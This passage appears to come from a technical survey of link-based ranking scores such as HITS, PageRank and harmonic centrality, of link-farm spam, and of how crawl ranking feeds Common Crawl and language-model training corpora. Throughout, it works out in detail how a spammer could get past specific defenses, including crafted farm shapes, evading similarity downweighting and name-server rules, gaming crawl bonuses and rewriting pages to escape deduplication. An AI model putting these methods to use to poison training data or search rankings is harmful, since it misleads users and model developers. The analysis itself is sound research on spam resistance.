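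The weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are a choice, and weights that fall faster with distance make a farm more valuable relative to a link from a central site. *Properties and Expressivity of Linear Geometric Centralities* (Boldi, Furia and Prezioso, 2025) studies all scores that multiply the number of sites at each distance by a weight and add up the results. If the weights were 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the link that added 10 million would add 2 million, and the farm would still add 70,000. If only direct links counted, that link would add 1, far less than the farm.

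The table below compares two ways of using 12 pages against the 1,000 hubs and 300 honest sources from the earlier example. The block is the 6-by-6 farm. In the star, eleven pages link to one target, which links back to them. Each number is the target's score divided by an honest source's score.

| Score | Block | Star |
|---|---|---|
| HITS | Honest sources fall to zero | Target falls to zero |
| SALSA | 1 | 1 |
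| PageRank | 0.48 | 9.7 |
| Harmonic centrality | 0.6 | 1.1 |

An attacker therefore has to know which score a system uses, or build a farm that works tolerably under several. The block is useless against PageRank, and the star that is best for PageRank gains nothing under HITS.

### A clique beside a ring

The case for harmonic centrality rests partly on axioms. In *Axioms for Centrality*, Boldi and Vigna (2013) tested eleven scores on simple graphs made from a clique, in which every page links to every other, and a ring, in which each page links only to the next.

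The size axiom concerns a clique and a ring with no links between them. If either one is kept at a fixed size and the other is made large enough, the pages in the one that grew should score higher. For the density axiom, the clique and the ring have the same number of pages, and one page in each links to the other. The connecting page in the clique should score higher than the one in the ring. Score monotonicity requires that a new link to a page always raises that page's score.

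HITS fails the size axiom badly. Three mutually linked pages have an eigenvalue of 4, while a ring of any length has an eigenvalue of 1, so every page in the ring scores zero, even if the ring has a billion pages. HITS also fails score monotonicity, because a new link between two pages outside the group with the largest eigenvalue leaves both at zero.

SALSA and PageRank give every page in the clique and the ring the same score, regardless of the size of either, so they fail the size axiom too. Under SALSA, a new link can lower a page's score by merging the page's group with one that contains a more popular page. In Boldi and Vigna's example, a second incoming link reduces a page's score from 1/6 to 2/15.

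| Score | Size | Density | Score monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of incoming links | Only when the clique grows | Yes | Yes |
| HITS | Only when the clique grows | Yes | No |
| SALSA | No | Yes | No |
| PageRank | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harmonic centrality | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the eleven scores, only harmonic centrality meets all three axioms. It meets the size axiom, but a ring may need to be far larger than a clique to outscore it. A page in a clique of k pages scores k−1, while a page in a ring of p pages scores 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(p−1), which grows very slowly as p increases. A ring of five pages is enough to beat a clique of three, but beating a clique of 20 takes a ring of about 100 million.

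These axioms don't measure resistance to manipulation. They describe how a score should respond to sincere links, and a spammer's links look the same in the graph. The density axiom requires a score to reward dense connections, which a farm's owner can manufacture. Score monotonicity is worse, because it guarantees that a link from a fake supporter raises the target's score. Harmonic centrality satisfies it by adding up to 1 for every planted domain. A score that ignored fake supporters would violate this axiom.

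Boldi and Vigna also tested the scores on 149 searches in a collection of 25 million web documents. Harmonic centrality gave the best results of the established link scores when they used all links, but fell behind SALSA and PageRank when they removed links within the same host. They caution that the differences have limited statistical significance. They measured how relevant the top results were and did not test the effect of adding a link farm.

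### Fake identities and the price of resisting them

Site owners can use their own links strategically even without fake pages. In *Incentive Compatible Ranking Systems*, Altman and Tennenholtz study participants who try to improve their own rank rather than make the ranking correct. They show that, in general, no ranking system that removes this incentive has all the basic properties one would want.

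Under harmonic centrality, for example, a page's outgoing links can't affect its own score, because the shortest route to a page ends there. But each link can raise another page's score, so an owner who cares only about rank does best by linking to nobody. If all owners did this, there would be no links to count. In *Quantifying Incentive Compatibility of Ranking Systems* (2006), Altman and Tennenholtz therefore measure how far a system falls short of incentive compatibility, and apply their measures to PageRank and other systems.

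Link farms add fake participants, which researchers call Sybils. According to Traupman's summary, Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that every symmetric reputation system is theoretically vulnerable to Sybils. A system is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of links, so that relabelling the participants changes nothing. HITS, SALSA, harmonic centrality and PageRank with uniformly random jumps are all symmetric.

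In *Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank*, Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues (2019) give a short argument that such scores can't be safe. Suppose a spammer copies every page on the web and links the copies to each other in the same way as the originals. A symmetric score gives each copy the same value as its original, so the copies get half of the total score, and the copy of the top page ties for first place.

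This attack is free only if new pages cost nothing, as the argument assumes. Copying Common Crawl's whole domain graph would require registering 118 million domains. The theorem is therefore little help in judging which symmetric score is safest in practice. Twelve pages are enough to defeat HITS in the earlier example, whereas an isolated farm needs millions of domains to approach the harmonic centrality of a well-connected site.

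The theorem need not apply to a score that treats some pages as special. One such score measures the maximum flow from a chosen trusted page to each other page through links of limited capacity. The total flow into a link farm cannot exceed the capacity of the links from real pages, however many fake pages the spammer creates. But a system that calculates the maximum separately for each page can give the full amount to every page in the farm, so one good link may still give the spammer many well-rated pages.

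In personalised PageRank, the random surfer similarly always jumps back to one trusted page instead of to a random one. A farm that no real page links to then scores zero, because the surfer never reaches it. If an outside page passes a score of λ to the target, the target gets αλ/(1−α²), or about 3.1λ. This formula doesn't include the number of supporters, so a thousand supporters raise the target's score no more than one does. The spammer has to get links from pages that already have a good score.

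Favoring a trusted page distorts the ranking. When α is 0.85, that page gets at least 15% of the total score, whatever its merits, and pages close to it also score too high. Honest new pages with no route from the trusted page get a score of zero, just like an isolated farm. Farach-Colton and colleagues point out that the extreme version, scoring only trusted pages, would be impossible to spam but useless for ranking the rest of the web.

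As a compromise, they propose calculating personalised PageRank from several trusted pages and keeping each page's lowest score, rescaled so that the scores add up to 1. A page that scores too high because it is near one trusted page will usually get a more reasonable score from another. With k trusted pages, spam resistance is at worst about 3k times lower than with one. The distortion is small if the trusted pages are chosen at random in a suitable way, their number grows with the logarithm of the total number of pages, and a random surfer's possible positions quickly spread through the whole graph.

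The web doesn't fully meet these conditions. A surfer who never jumps would get stuck at any of the 63% of domains in Common Crawl's graph that have no outgoing links. An operator who picks the trusted pages at random may pick one that a spammer owns or can buy, and vetting the pages carefully would mean the choice is no longer random.

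## Experiments: HITS and its repairs on real web graphs

Between 1997 and 2006, several research teams ran HITS on real search results, and small, densely linked groups of pages repeatedly ranked at the top. Many of these groups were accidental, such as those formed when a company linked all its own sites together. Researchers improved the results a lot by counting hosts instead of pages, checking each page's text or removing suspicious links. But nobody tested these repairs against a spammer who knew about them, and most of them look easy to get around.

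### Capture by accident

Lempel and Moran compared HITS with SALSA on four queries in February 1999, using search results and links from AltaVista. Before scoring, they removed 38% of the links, mainly those within a domain and those they recognised as advertisements.

For "Java", with 2,810 pages, the top ten HITS authorities all belonged to EarthWeb, a company with several sites about computing. The sites had different domain names, so the filter didn't remove the links between them. SALSA kept the first three in its top ten, replaced the other seven, and ranked Sun Microsystems' Java site first.

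MSN pages took the top 30 places in the search for "movies" for a similar reason. Microsoft also ran city guides called Sidewalk, and the film page of each guide linked to almost all of the same MSN pages. These links form the same block as in the earlier farm example, with hubs on one domain and targets on another. When Lempel and Moran deleted the 30 MSN pages from the matrix, HITS returned a list much like SALSA's, which included the Internet Movie Database and the big studios.

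In the other two searches, HITS found relevant pages but only from one community. Its top ten for "abortion" were all pro-life pages, while SALSA's had six pro-choice and four pro-life pages.

Lempel and Moran used no independent judges, and their four queries are too few to show how often HITS fails. Borodin and colleagues tested HITS and ten other algorithms on 34 queries, using graphs of 742 to 11,659 pages built from Google's results. On average, seven people rated the top results for each query without knowing which algorithm had returned them. Most of the raters were the researchers' friends and fellow students.

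| Algorithm | Relevant pages in top ten | Highly relevant pages in top ten | Queries with no relevant page |
|---|---|---|---|
| HITS | 47% | 21% | 11 |
| PageRank | 48% | 22% | 0 |
| Number of incoming links | 61% | 36% | 1 |
| SALSA | 62% | 37% | 1 |
| BFS | 78% | 44% | 0 |

The quality of HITS's results varied widely between queries, which its average does not show. All ten results were relevant for six queries, including "Shakespeare" and "death penalty", but none were relevant for eleven others, including "recipes" and "basketball". For "gun control", HITS settled on a group of 69 pages that were unrelated to guns and had no links to the rest of the 2,955-page graph.

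The dense group for "abortion" was relevant and much larger. In it, 37 pages from one religious group all linked to the same 288 pages. These 10,656 links are nearly half of all the links in the graph and give the dense group an eigenvalue of at least 10,656. A link farm with separate hubs and targets would need at least 207 pages to exceed that, compared with 12 in the earlier example.

BFS did best. It scores a page by how many other pages are within reach, not by how many routes lead to them, so extra routes inside a dense group add little.

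PageRank failed for a different reason. It favoured a page when the pages linking to it linked to nothing else, especially if it linked back to some of them. This is close to the star-shaped link pattern that works best for a PageRank spammer, but on the web it is often just a home page and the inner pages that link back to it. The test may underrate PageRank because the researchers built the base sets for HITS.

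### One vote per host

In *Improved Algorithms for Topic Distillation in a Hyperlinked Environment*, Bharat and Henzinger (1998) found that many pages on one host often link to the same outside page. A host is the part of a web address between "http://" and the next slash. If 50 pages on a host do this, HITS counts 50 endorsements, although one person or organisation probably made all the links.

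Host weighting is a repair to HITS that reduces the weight of multiple links between the same two hosts. If k pages on one host link to the same page on another, each link counts as 1/k when HITS calculates the linked page's authority score. If one page links to m pages on another host, each link counts as 1/m when HITS calculates the linking page's hub score.

The test of host weighting used 28 queries, with about 2,000 pages in each graph. Three volunteers rated the results, and a page counted as relevant only if at least two of them considered it both on topic and a good example of an authority. Host weighting raised the share of relevant pages in the top ten from 46% to 58%. For the five topics with the fewest search results, the share rose only from 18% to 24%.

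Suppose all six hubs of the 6-by-6 link farm are on one host and all six targets are on another. Each target now gets the average of the hub scores instead of their sum, and each hub gets the average of the target scores. The farm's eigenvalue falls from 36 to 1, well below the honest group's 30, so the honest group gets the top authority scores.

If the owner spreads the hubs evenly over *a* hosts and the targets over *b* hosts, the eigenvalue is *a*×*b*. Twelve hosts with one page each bring it back to 36. Host weighting therefore makes the spammer add hosts instead of pages, but the owner of example.com can create a.example.com, b.example.com and as many others as they like without registering another domain.

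Host weighting also does nothing against page F, the single page that links to 300 good sources and a target, if the 300 sources are on different hosts. F then has only one link to each host, so no link loses weight. In a similar pattern, a search result with few incoming links and many outgoing ones dominates the scores. *Improvement of HITS-based Algorithms on Web Documents* (Li, Shang and Zhang, 2002) proposes changing the weights of the links into such pages. According to Wu and Davison, this version of HITS remains vulnerable to link farms.

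### Checking the text

Bharat and Henzinger found that irrelevant pages in the graph were a much more common problem than hosts reinforcing each other's scores. For the query "jaguar and car", HITS drifted to the home pages of car manufacturers in general.

To measure relevance, they joined the first 1,000 words of every page in the search results into one long query. They then gave each page in the graph a relevance weight by comparing its words with this query, counting words that are rare on the web more heavily. One can delete pages with low weights, or multiply each page's hub and authority scores by its weight before passing them on.

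Deleting every page below the median weight, on top of host weighting, raised the share of relevant authorities in the top ten from 58% to 65%. A faster version ran HITS, checked the text of the highest-scoring pages, deleted the irrelevant ones and repeated the process until it had checked 100 pages or found enough relevant ones at the top. It raised the share to 67% overall and to 64% for the five rarest topics, where host weighting alone had given 24%.

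Checking the text helped most on narrow topics, where a small farm should also succeed most easily. But the check catches a densely linked group of pages only if the group is off topic. The MSN pages in the search for "movies" would probably have failed it. A spammer who wants to rank for "kettle" can write about kettles on every page of the farm, and if some of those pages are among the search results, their words also become part of the long query.

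### Counting near-identical pages once

Host weighting misses copies that are spread over many hosts. *Downweighting Tightly Knit Communities in World Wide Web Rankings* (Roberts and Rosenthal, 2003) therefore compares the links on pages instead of their addresses. It uses an earlier set of graphs for "abortion" (2,293 pages) and "gun control" (2,137 pages).

In the "abortion" graph, a marketing site ranked first among the HITS authorities, and eight of the top ten were Amazon shop pages. They ranked high because 106 near-identical pages all linked to them. Many of the Amazon addresses contain the tag "youdebatecom", so the 106 pages probably belonged to a debating site that put the same shop links on every page. SALSA did only a little better, with six Amazon pages in its top ten, because 106 incoming links are a lot even when counted separately.

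Their simpler repair, similarity downweighting, has three steps:

1. For each pair of pages, divide the number of pages that both link to by the number that at least one of them links to. Identical sets of links give 1, and sets with nothing in common give 0.
2. For each link to a page T, add up the similarities between the linking page and all the pages that link to T, including itself. This estimates how many copies of the linking page there are.
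3. Count the link as one divided by that sum, and add up the results to get T's score.

If 106 pages with identical links all link to T, each link counts as 1/106 and T's score is 1. In the experiment, the Amazon pages scored just over 1, while the new top ten scored between 7.7 and 9.5. Nine of these ten were related to abortion, but most were pro-life. A second method, which sorts pages into clusters at random many times and averages the results, gave a better mix of pro-life and pro-choice pages. Roberts and Rosenthal judged relevance themselves.

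A spammer can defeat similarity downweighting without adding pages, by making the copies' lists of links less alike. Suppose each of the 106 pages links to T and to nine other pages in the base set, and no two share any of those nine. Any two pages then have one link in common out of 19, so their similarity is 1/19. Each link to T counts as 1/(1 + 105/19), or about 0.15, and T's score is about 16, well above the 9.5 of the best page in the experiment.

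### Deliberate farms

Nobody seems to have been trying to fool HITS in these cases, but by 2005 many people were trying to fool search engines. Wu and Davison saw the results when they downloaded 2.1 million pages for their 412 queries. The top ten authorities for "wireless phone company" were closely linked sites with names like lowcostwireless4u.com and cheapwireless4u.com, and those for "credit card application" were online casinos.

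Wu and Davison looked for groups of sites that link to each other:

1. For each page, list the other domains that link to it and the other domains that it links to. If at least three domains are on both lists, mark the page as bad.
2. Mark any page that links to at least three bad pages, and repeat until there are no more to mark.
3. Delete all links between bad pages, but keep the pages, so that links from elsewhere still count.

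They then applied a form of host weighting and ranked the pages by the weighted number of incoming links. In a blind test with 20 queries, 28 people rated 72.6% of this method's top ten results relevant, against 42.8% for HITS with host weighting and 23.6% for plain HITS.

This comparison changes two things, because the new method removes suspicious links and replaces HITS with a link count. In *Improvements of HITS Algorithms for Spam Links*, Asano, Tezuka and Nishizeki (2008) separated the two changes by adding Wu and Davison's detection to HITS with host weighting. The average number of relevant pages in the top ten rose only from 2.50 to 3.57. The topics and judges were different, but much of Wu and Davison's improvement may have come from replacing HITS.

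Asano and colleagues ran their tests from December 2005 to January 2006 on 14 topics, such as "canoe" and "wine", with graphs of 1,920 to 12,964 pages. Plain HITS found no relevant pages for 11 of the 14 topics. They noticed that the pages of a link farm often shared a name server, the machine that translates a site's name into a numerical address. They therefore removed every link between pages with the same name server and gave one vote to each name server, rather than to each host as host weighting does.

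They combined this with a trust score. A page that links to search results on at least two hosts gets one point for each of those hosts. Every page it links to then receives those points divided by the number of hosts the linking page links to. A page's final score is its authority score plus its share of all the trust.

| Version of HITS | Average relevant pages in top ten | Topics with at least nine |
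|---|---|---|
| Plain HITS | 1.71 | 2 |
| Host weighting | 2.50 | 2 |
| Host weighting and Wu and Davison's detection | 3.57 | 3 |
| One vote per domain | 4.93 | 6 |
| One vote per numerical (IP) address | 5.07 | 6 |
| One vote per name server | 6.93 | 8 |
| Host weighting and trust score | 7.71 | 6 |
| One vote per name server and trust score | 8.79 | 12 |

Wu and Davison's detection did poorly here partly because it relies on links in both directions. For four topics, Asano and colleagues found link farms in which few hosts linked back to each other. In the 6-by-6 farm, no target links back to a hub, so no page links to a domain that also links to it, and the method marks no pages.

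One-way links also defeat some methods designed for much larger graphs. Saito, Toyoda and colleagues looked for link farms among 5.8 million Japanese sites with 283 million links. They first split the graph into strongly connected components, which are sets of sites where each can reach all the others by following links. If each page of the 6-by-6 farm is a separate site, no site in it can reach another and get back, so this step would split the farm into 12 components of one site each.

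A spammer can beat the name server rule by hosting the farm's domain names with several companies, which costs more than inventing subdomains, but not much. The trust score is easier to beat. Suppose a planted page links to two search results on different hosts and to a target on a third. The page has two points, and this total is divided by three, so the target gets 2/3 of a point. The most it can get from any page is 1. The trust score doesn't limit how many pages on one host can do this, so 100 such pages give the target about 67 points, as long as the target has a different name server.

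All these methods can also penalize honest sites. One of the link farms that Asano and colleagues describe consists of the news, music, film, health and map sections of Infoseek, a Japanese web portal. For the query "cheese", the versions that removed links within a domain, address or name server found no relevant pages, while host weighting and the trust score found ten. The links they removed included good ones between related sites. Blogs that share a hosting company would have the same problem.

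Wu and Davison came closest to testing their method on independently identified link farms. The Swiss search engine search.ch gave them a graph of 317,640 domains and a list of 732 spam sites. Their method marked 730 of the 732, but it also marked about 69,700 other domains, for a total of 22% of the graph. Some of these other domains were certainly honest, including the Swiss government's main site, which exchanges links with the national library and other public bodies. That site stayed in the top group under PageRank because the method deletes links rather than sites.

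The web data in these experiments are about twenty years old, and the judged samples are small. The starting pages came from Google, Yahoo or AltaVista, which had their own defences against spam, so the researchers tested HITS on what was left after some filtering. More importantly, the link farms were built to fool those search engines. Their owners had no reason to avoid reciprocal links or shared name servers unless the search engines were already checking for these signs.

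### Trust from chosen pages

*Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (2018) measures a ranking's resistance to spam by how much a spammer must spend to gain a given amount of score. If new pages are free to create, any ranking that uses no trusted pages has zero resistance by this measure.

TrustRank, which Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen proposed in 2004, works much like personalised PageRank but starts from a set of pages chosen because they are known to be good. It assumes that good pages seldom link to spam. Wu and Davison report that its inventors tested it on several billion pages and found more good pages than with PageRank.

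As with personalised PageRank, a spammer needs a link from a page that already has some trust, and spammers do get such links. In *A Method for Detecting Hijacked Sites by Web Spammer using Link-based Algorithms*, Chung, Toyoda and Kitsuregawa study trustworthy sites that link to untrustworthy ones. They find these sites by comparing two versions of PageRank, one that measures how trustworthy a site is and one that measures how much it looks like spam.

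Distrust can also spread backwards, from spam to the pages that link to it. Wu and Davison describe one such method, BadRank, which some people in the search industry believed a commercial search engine was using. They object that it spreads distrust too far. If a student joins a link exchange, the university department that links to the student's home page also gets a bad score. Their own rule, which requires three bad links, avoids this, but a spammer who knows the rule can safely use two.

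### HITS on 463 million pages

HITS did much better in its largest test. *HITS on the Web* (Najork, Zaragoza and Taylor, 2007) used a crawl of 463 million pages with 17.6 billion links, and 28,043 queries from the log of Microsoft's MSN Search. Judges had rated about 17 results for each query on a six-point scale. Each method's score measured how well its top ten results agreed with these ratings, with more weight on the highest places and 1 for a perfect ranking.

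| Method | Agreement with judges |
|---|---|
| BM25F (text, including the text of incoming links) | 0.221 |
| Number of links from other domains | 0.106 |
| HITS, using only links between domains | 0.104 |
| PageRank | 0.092 |
| HITS, using all links | 0.090 |
| Random order | 0.011 |

In the experiments by Najork and colleagues, HITS did about as well as a simple link count and better than PageRank, with no sign of the collapse that Asano and colleagues saw. One likely reason is that Najork and colleagues used the scores only to rank pages that the search engine had already returned for the query. A dense group of unrelated pages could still distort the scores, but it couldn't put casino pages in the top ten unless the search engine had returned them.

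The test also put all the link scores at a disadvantage. The crawl covered only 14% of the results, and judges had rated fewer than 1% of the results, chosen from among those a commercial search engine ranked highly. The researchers counted every unrated page as irrelevant, so a method lost points when it ranked a good but unrated page at the top.

Najork (2007) then ran SALSA on the same crawl and queries, where it did substantially better than HITS. A comment signed "Marc", evidently by Najork, on Linden's (2007) blog post *HITS PageRank and keeping it simple* mentions experiments with PageRank. Changing where the random surfer jumps, to make PageRank more resistant to spam, improved its results somewhat but left it far behind BM25F. BM25F is also vulnerable to link farms, because it uses the words in links to a page, and a farm's owner can write those words.

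## Documents: where link scores enter AI data pipelines

In the AI data pipelines that developers have described publicly, link scores mainly help decide which pages a crawler fetches. Common Crawl ranks domains by harmonic centrality and sets a higher page limit for those that rank higher. Developers then filter the pages by their text, and sometimes by lists of unwanted sites. These pipelines do not use HITS. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) mentions HITS only as a classical method of link analysis and finds no link score among the filters in production use.

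### How Common Crawl ranks domains

In the talk *Common Crawl*, Nagel (2023), an engineer at Common Crawl, describes three periods, including 2008 to 2012, when the crawler used PageRank, and a period starting in 2013, when it relied on blekko. This search engine donated its rankings and other data on 140 million sites, which Common Crawl hoped would help it avoid spam. In 2016 the crawler still didn't follow links directly. When David (2016), in *how complete is CommonCrawl?*, asked why it had missed a page that a crawled home page linked to, Nagel replied that following links would bring in too many duplicates and too much spam.

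Common Crawl (2017) began using harmonic centrality in May 2017, when it released the first web graph of its own, with 385 million hosts, and used the ranking to expand its crawl. It preferred harmonic centrality to PageRank because spam had less influence on the scores. The graph included every type of link, even purely technical ones to JavaScript libraries and web fonts. The owner of a popular script therefore got a link from each site that loaded it, even though those sites didn't intend the link as a recommendation.

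Each ranking now uses links from three monthly crawls and guides the next three. In *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit*, Burns (June 2026) still described Common Crawl as setting its priorities by harmonic centrality.

### From a domain's rank to a page in the archive

Nagel explained how the crawler picks individual URLs in his answer to Thrush (2022), in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*:

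1. Collect candidate URLs from the previous crawl, from a short side crawl that starts at home pages, and from sitemaps, which are lists of pages that site owners publish for crawlers. Chance and ranking signals both affect which URLs enter the database, and each host and domain has a limit. URLs that the crawler hasn't come across for 13 months drop out.
2. Score each URL in the database. Start with the page's link-based score and add a little for every day since the last fetch, or more if the URL is new. Subtract a little for every day since the crawler last saw the URL, and more if the last fetch returned an error.
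3. Discard URLs whose score is below a threshold.
4. Sort the rest by score, and take URLs from each host and domain until it reaches its limit.

A domain's rank determines the limits. It affects discovery, because the crawler always samples the home pages or sitemaps of top-ranking domains but only sometimes those of lower-ranking ones. It also contributes to each page's starting score. Common Crawl spreads the domain's score over its pages by counting incoming links or by using OPIC, a quick approximation of PageRank.

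The second step gives new URLs a bonus, which helps someone planting pages. A link farm can also keep its own pages from losing points or expiring by continuing to link to them.

At the time of Nagel's talk, the database held 25 billion URLs. About 4 billion of them went onto the list for a crawl, and the crawler fetched 3 billion successfully. The limits for 2022 were:

| Limit | Top domains | Domains ranked below 64 million, or new |
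|---|---|---|
| URLs per domain | 35 million | 1,000 |
| URLs per host | 150,000 | 800 |
| Subdomains | 500,000 | 6 |

Between these extremes, the limits follow a logarithmic scale. Common Crawl doesn't seem to have published newer figures. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) confirms that host budgets, centrality thresholds and deletion cutoffs still steer the crawl, but it doesn't give the number of pages allowed per domain. The crawls have become smaller. Common Crawl collected 2.16 billion pages in October 2026.

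A limit of 1,000 URLs doesn't constrain a planted site of twenty pages. Ostendorff examined 5.7 million hosts in a crawl from early 2024, and for most of them the crawler had fetched nearly all the URLs it had discovered, though it may not have discovered many. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the archive usually holds only a randomly selected part of a site. A higher rank therefore helps a small site mainly by getting its pages discovered, while a very large site also needs it to raise the limit.

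Paris and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the domains within Common Crawl's reach appear in every crawl, while the rest appear in only some. But developers combine many crawls (104 for Olmo 3), so a planted site that one month's crawl misses has many other chances to be included.

Someone can also plant a page on a domain that already ranks highly. Common Crawl treats all blogs on blogspot.com as one domain, which ranked 24th in its mid-2021 graph, so a free blog there comes under the generous limits for top domains. But blogspot.com had about 5.2 million known subdomains, and with a limit of 500,000, fewer than one in ten can enter a crawl.

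### The spam cluster of October 2017

In October 2017, a few months after Common Crawl switched to harmonic centrality, its crawler fetched 56 million pages from 70,000 domains in a cluster of spam sites. The spam made up about 1.5% of the pages in that month's crawl and less than 0.3% of the domains.

The links revealed a much larger cluster, which Nagel put at 320,000 domains with 2.5 billion subdomains in his 2023 talk. He had given slightly lower figures in *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs Aug/Sept/Oct 2017* (Nagel, 2017), where he estimated that link spam might account for at least half of the 5.1 billion hosts in the new graph. The host graph was so large that Common Crawl first published it without PageRank scores. It added them in February 2018 with help from Sebastiano Vigna, who had worked on the axioms for harmonic centrality.

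The subdomains create a lot of work for a crawler even when it fetches few pages from them, because it has to look up each one's address and download a file of rules about what crawlers may fetch.

Common Crawl's *November 2017 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2017) announced its first active measures against link spam. Common Crawl began to penalise spam domains, partly to keep them from dominating later crawls. It also limited the number of subdomains per domain and tried to detect and block the worst spam clusters. Until then, it had directed its crawler towards relevant content without excluding spam, which it considers a valid object of research.

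The limit on subdomains reduces the crawler's work, but it does not necessarily reduce the number of spam pages. The cluster had about 7,800 subdomains per domain, far more than the six allowed for a low-ranked domain in 2022. But in 2017 the crawler fetched an average of only 800 pages from each of the 70,000 domains, within the 2022 limit of 1,000. Without detection, the same domains could have supplied up to 70 million pages under the 2022 limits, more than they did in 2017.

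Detection therefore matters more. Nagel looks for low-ranking domains with too many outgoing links or subdomains. One of his tests multiplies a domain's rank number by its number of known subdomains. In the 2021 graph, 6suqmv2.site came first, with a rank of about 33.8 million and 993,576 subdomains. Its product is about 270,000 times that of blogspot.com, which has more subdomains but ranks near the top. Once Nagel has identified a few domains in a cluster, he finds the rest by looking for a group in which every domain can be reached from every other by following links.

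A link farm can avoid having a suspicious number of subdomains by putting one host on each domain. It can avoid the search for connected groups by using links that run only one way, like those in the 6-by-6 farm. The owner has to register more domains, and the domains must not have too many outgoing links either.

Harmonic centrality doesn't solve this problem, because even a badly ranked domain gets a small allowance. The twelve worst domains in Nagel's example ranked between 33.7 million and 60.7 million, which was high enough in 2022 to get more than the minimum allowance. A farm with many domains can combine these allowances, much as a PageRank farm combines the small scores its pages get from random jumps.

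### Other ways to set a crawl budget

IRLbot, a research crawler built at Texas A&M University, ranks domains by the number of other domains that link to them. According to Cui, Sparkman and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Domain Ranking in Large-Scale Web Crawls*, each of the top 10,000 domains gets a crawl budget based on its rank, and all other domains get the same fixed budget. Early versions lacked this ranking and regularly got stuck in spam. If each spam page links to 1,000 invented hostnames that all work, the crawler has a billion pages in its queue after following links three levels deep.

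Cui and colleagues ranked the domains in two large crawls by four methods and checked the top 1,000 by hand. PageRank and OPIC each had more than 30 spam domains in the top 1,000, including at least one in the top ten. Ranking domains by the number of domains linking to them reduced the spam to a third or a quarter of that, and the first spam domain came 25th in one crawl and 83rd in the other. The best method counted the domains exactly two links away, and had one spam domain in the top 1,000 in one crawl and two in the other. They didn't test harmonic centrality.

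These results favour counting domains instead of pages, but a link farm's operator can register many domains too. If all 320,000 domains in the 2017 cluster linked to one target, IRLbot's ranking would count each one as an endorsement.

More recent proposals for AI crawlers largely replace link scores with predictions of how useful a page will be for training. In *Craw4LLM*, Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025) score each newly found page with a text classifier and follow links from the highest-scoring pages first. They simulated this on 900 million English pages from a search engine's index, and trained a small language model (411 million parameters) on the 20 million pages that each crawling method collected.

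The Craw4LLM paper compares the models with a reference model trained on pages that the same classifier rated in the top tenth of the whole collection. On 23 tests, the model trained on Craw4LLM's pages reached 95.3% of the reference model's performance. The model trained on randomly crawled pages reached 78.1%, and the one trained by crawling the pages with the most incoming links first reached only 69.5%.

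Craw4LLM lacks the protection that Lempel and Moran saw in links, because it scores pages by text that the pages' authors fully control. Its published algorithm sets no limit per site, so a site that generates endless interlinked pages in a style the classifier scores highly could in principle fill the queue. Yu and colleagues note that they left out several policies that real crawlers need.

Ostendorff proposes a crawler that samples three pages from each host, scores their text, and fetches more from the hosts that score best. In simulations using pages Common Crawl had already fetched, this collected up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same depth. Favouring hosts with high harmonic centrality made hardly any difference. A spammer could respond by hiding a few false pages in a mostly respectable site.

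Some crawlers avoid the problem by starting from chosen sites. *Data Scout* (2026) describes a crawler of this kind for specialised corpora and tests it with a limit of 5,000 pages per starting site. About 28% of the pages were relevant when the crawler stayed on the starting subdomain, compared with 20% when it could visit other subdomains of the same domain. A link farm gains nothing from such a crawler unless somebody chooses one of its sites as a starting point.

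### What the filters use

Once a page is in Common Crawl, its links usually stop mattering. *CCNet* (2019), an early and influential pipeline, starts from plain-text files that no longer contain links. It removes repeated paragraphs, identifies the language, and measures how well a language model predicts the text. C4, a corpus that Google researchers built at about the same time, also uses only text. Its rules remove repeated passages, lines that don't end in punctuation, and pages with obscene words.

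Later pipelines also check URLs. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score for suspicious words in a URL. RefinedWeb also excludes some common high-quality sources, so a site's absence doesn't mean that it is bad.

| Corpus | Check on addresses | Check on text |
|---|---|---|
| CCNet | None | Language, predictability |
| C4 | None | Rules, language |
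| RefinedWeb | Blocklist, suspicious words | Rules, language |
| FineWeb | Blocklist | Rules, language |
| DCLM | Blocklist | Rules, language, quality classifier |
| Dolma 3 | Blocklist | Rules, language, quality classifier |

A blocklist can reflect link analysis indirectly if its compilers used links to find spam, but a newly registered domain won't be on it yet.

*DataComp-LM* (DCLM, 2024) compares several ways of choosing documents, including a link score that keeps the 20% of documents with the highest PageRank, and finds that a simple text classifier works best. The final corpus keeps the top 10% of documents by the classifier's score. Ostendorff adds that when DCLM's developers sorted documents into five groups by PageRank, no group did better than a random sample.

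In Ostendorff's sample, harmonic centrality has a correlation of −0.08 with the DCLM classifier's score across all hosts, but +0.06 among English hosts alone. Language differences may have hidden a weak positive relationship, because the classifier scores non-English hosts much higher than English ones and centrality also varies with language. Both correlations are too weak for centrality to be a useful filter.

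Human votes have some influence on DCLM's classifier. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the classifier's examples of good text came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic instructions and answers, and from the answers with the most votes on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The votes helped define a style, which a page can match without receiving any votes or links.

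Deduplication also limits what a site gains from frequent crawling. *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* (Burns, 2026) sets out an argument popular with marketers that sites with higher harmonic centrality get crawled more often, so they appear in more archives and make up more of the training data. Their share of the training data depends on how developers handle repeated captures. RefinedWeb's developers removed URLs that earlier crawls had already supplied. *Olmo 3* explains that Dolma 3's developers removed exact copies across all crawls and kept only the most recent document from each cluster of near-copies.

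The argument works better for FineWeb, whose developers removed duplicates only within each crawl. A page that Common Crawl fetched in ten different months could therefore enter FineWeb ten times. Such repeats are less likely for pages that rarely change, because Common Crawl (2026) says that it revisits them less and less often. A spammer could get around both this policy and deduplication by rewriting a page between crawls, which would make the crawler return and the copies harder to match.

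### When human links chose the data

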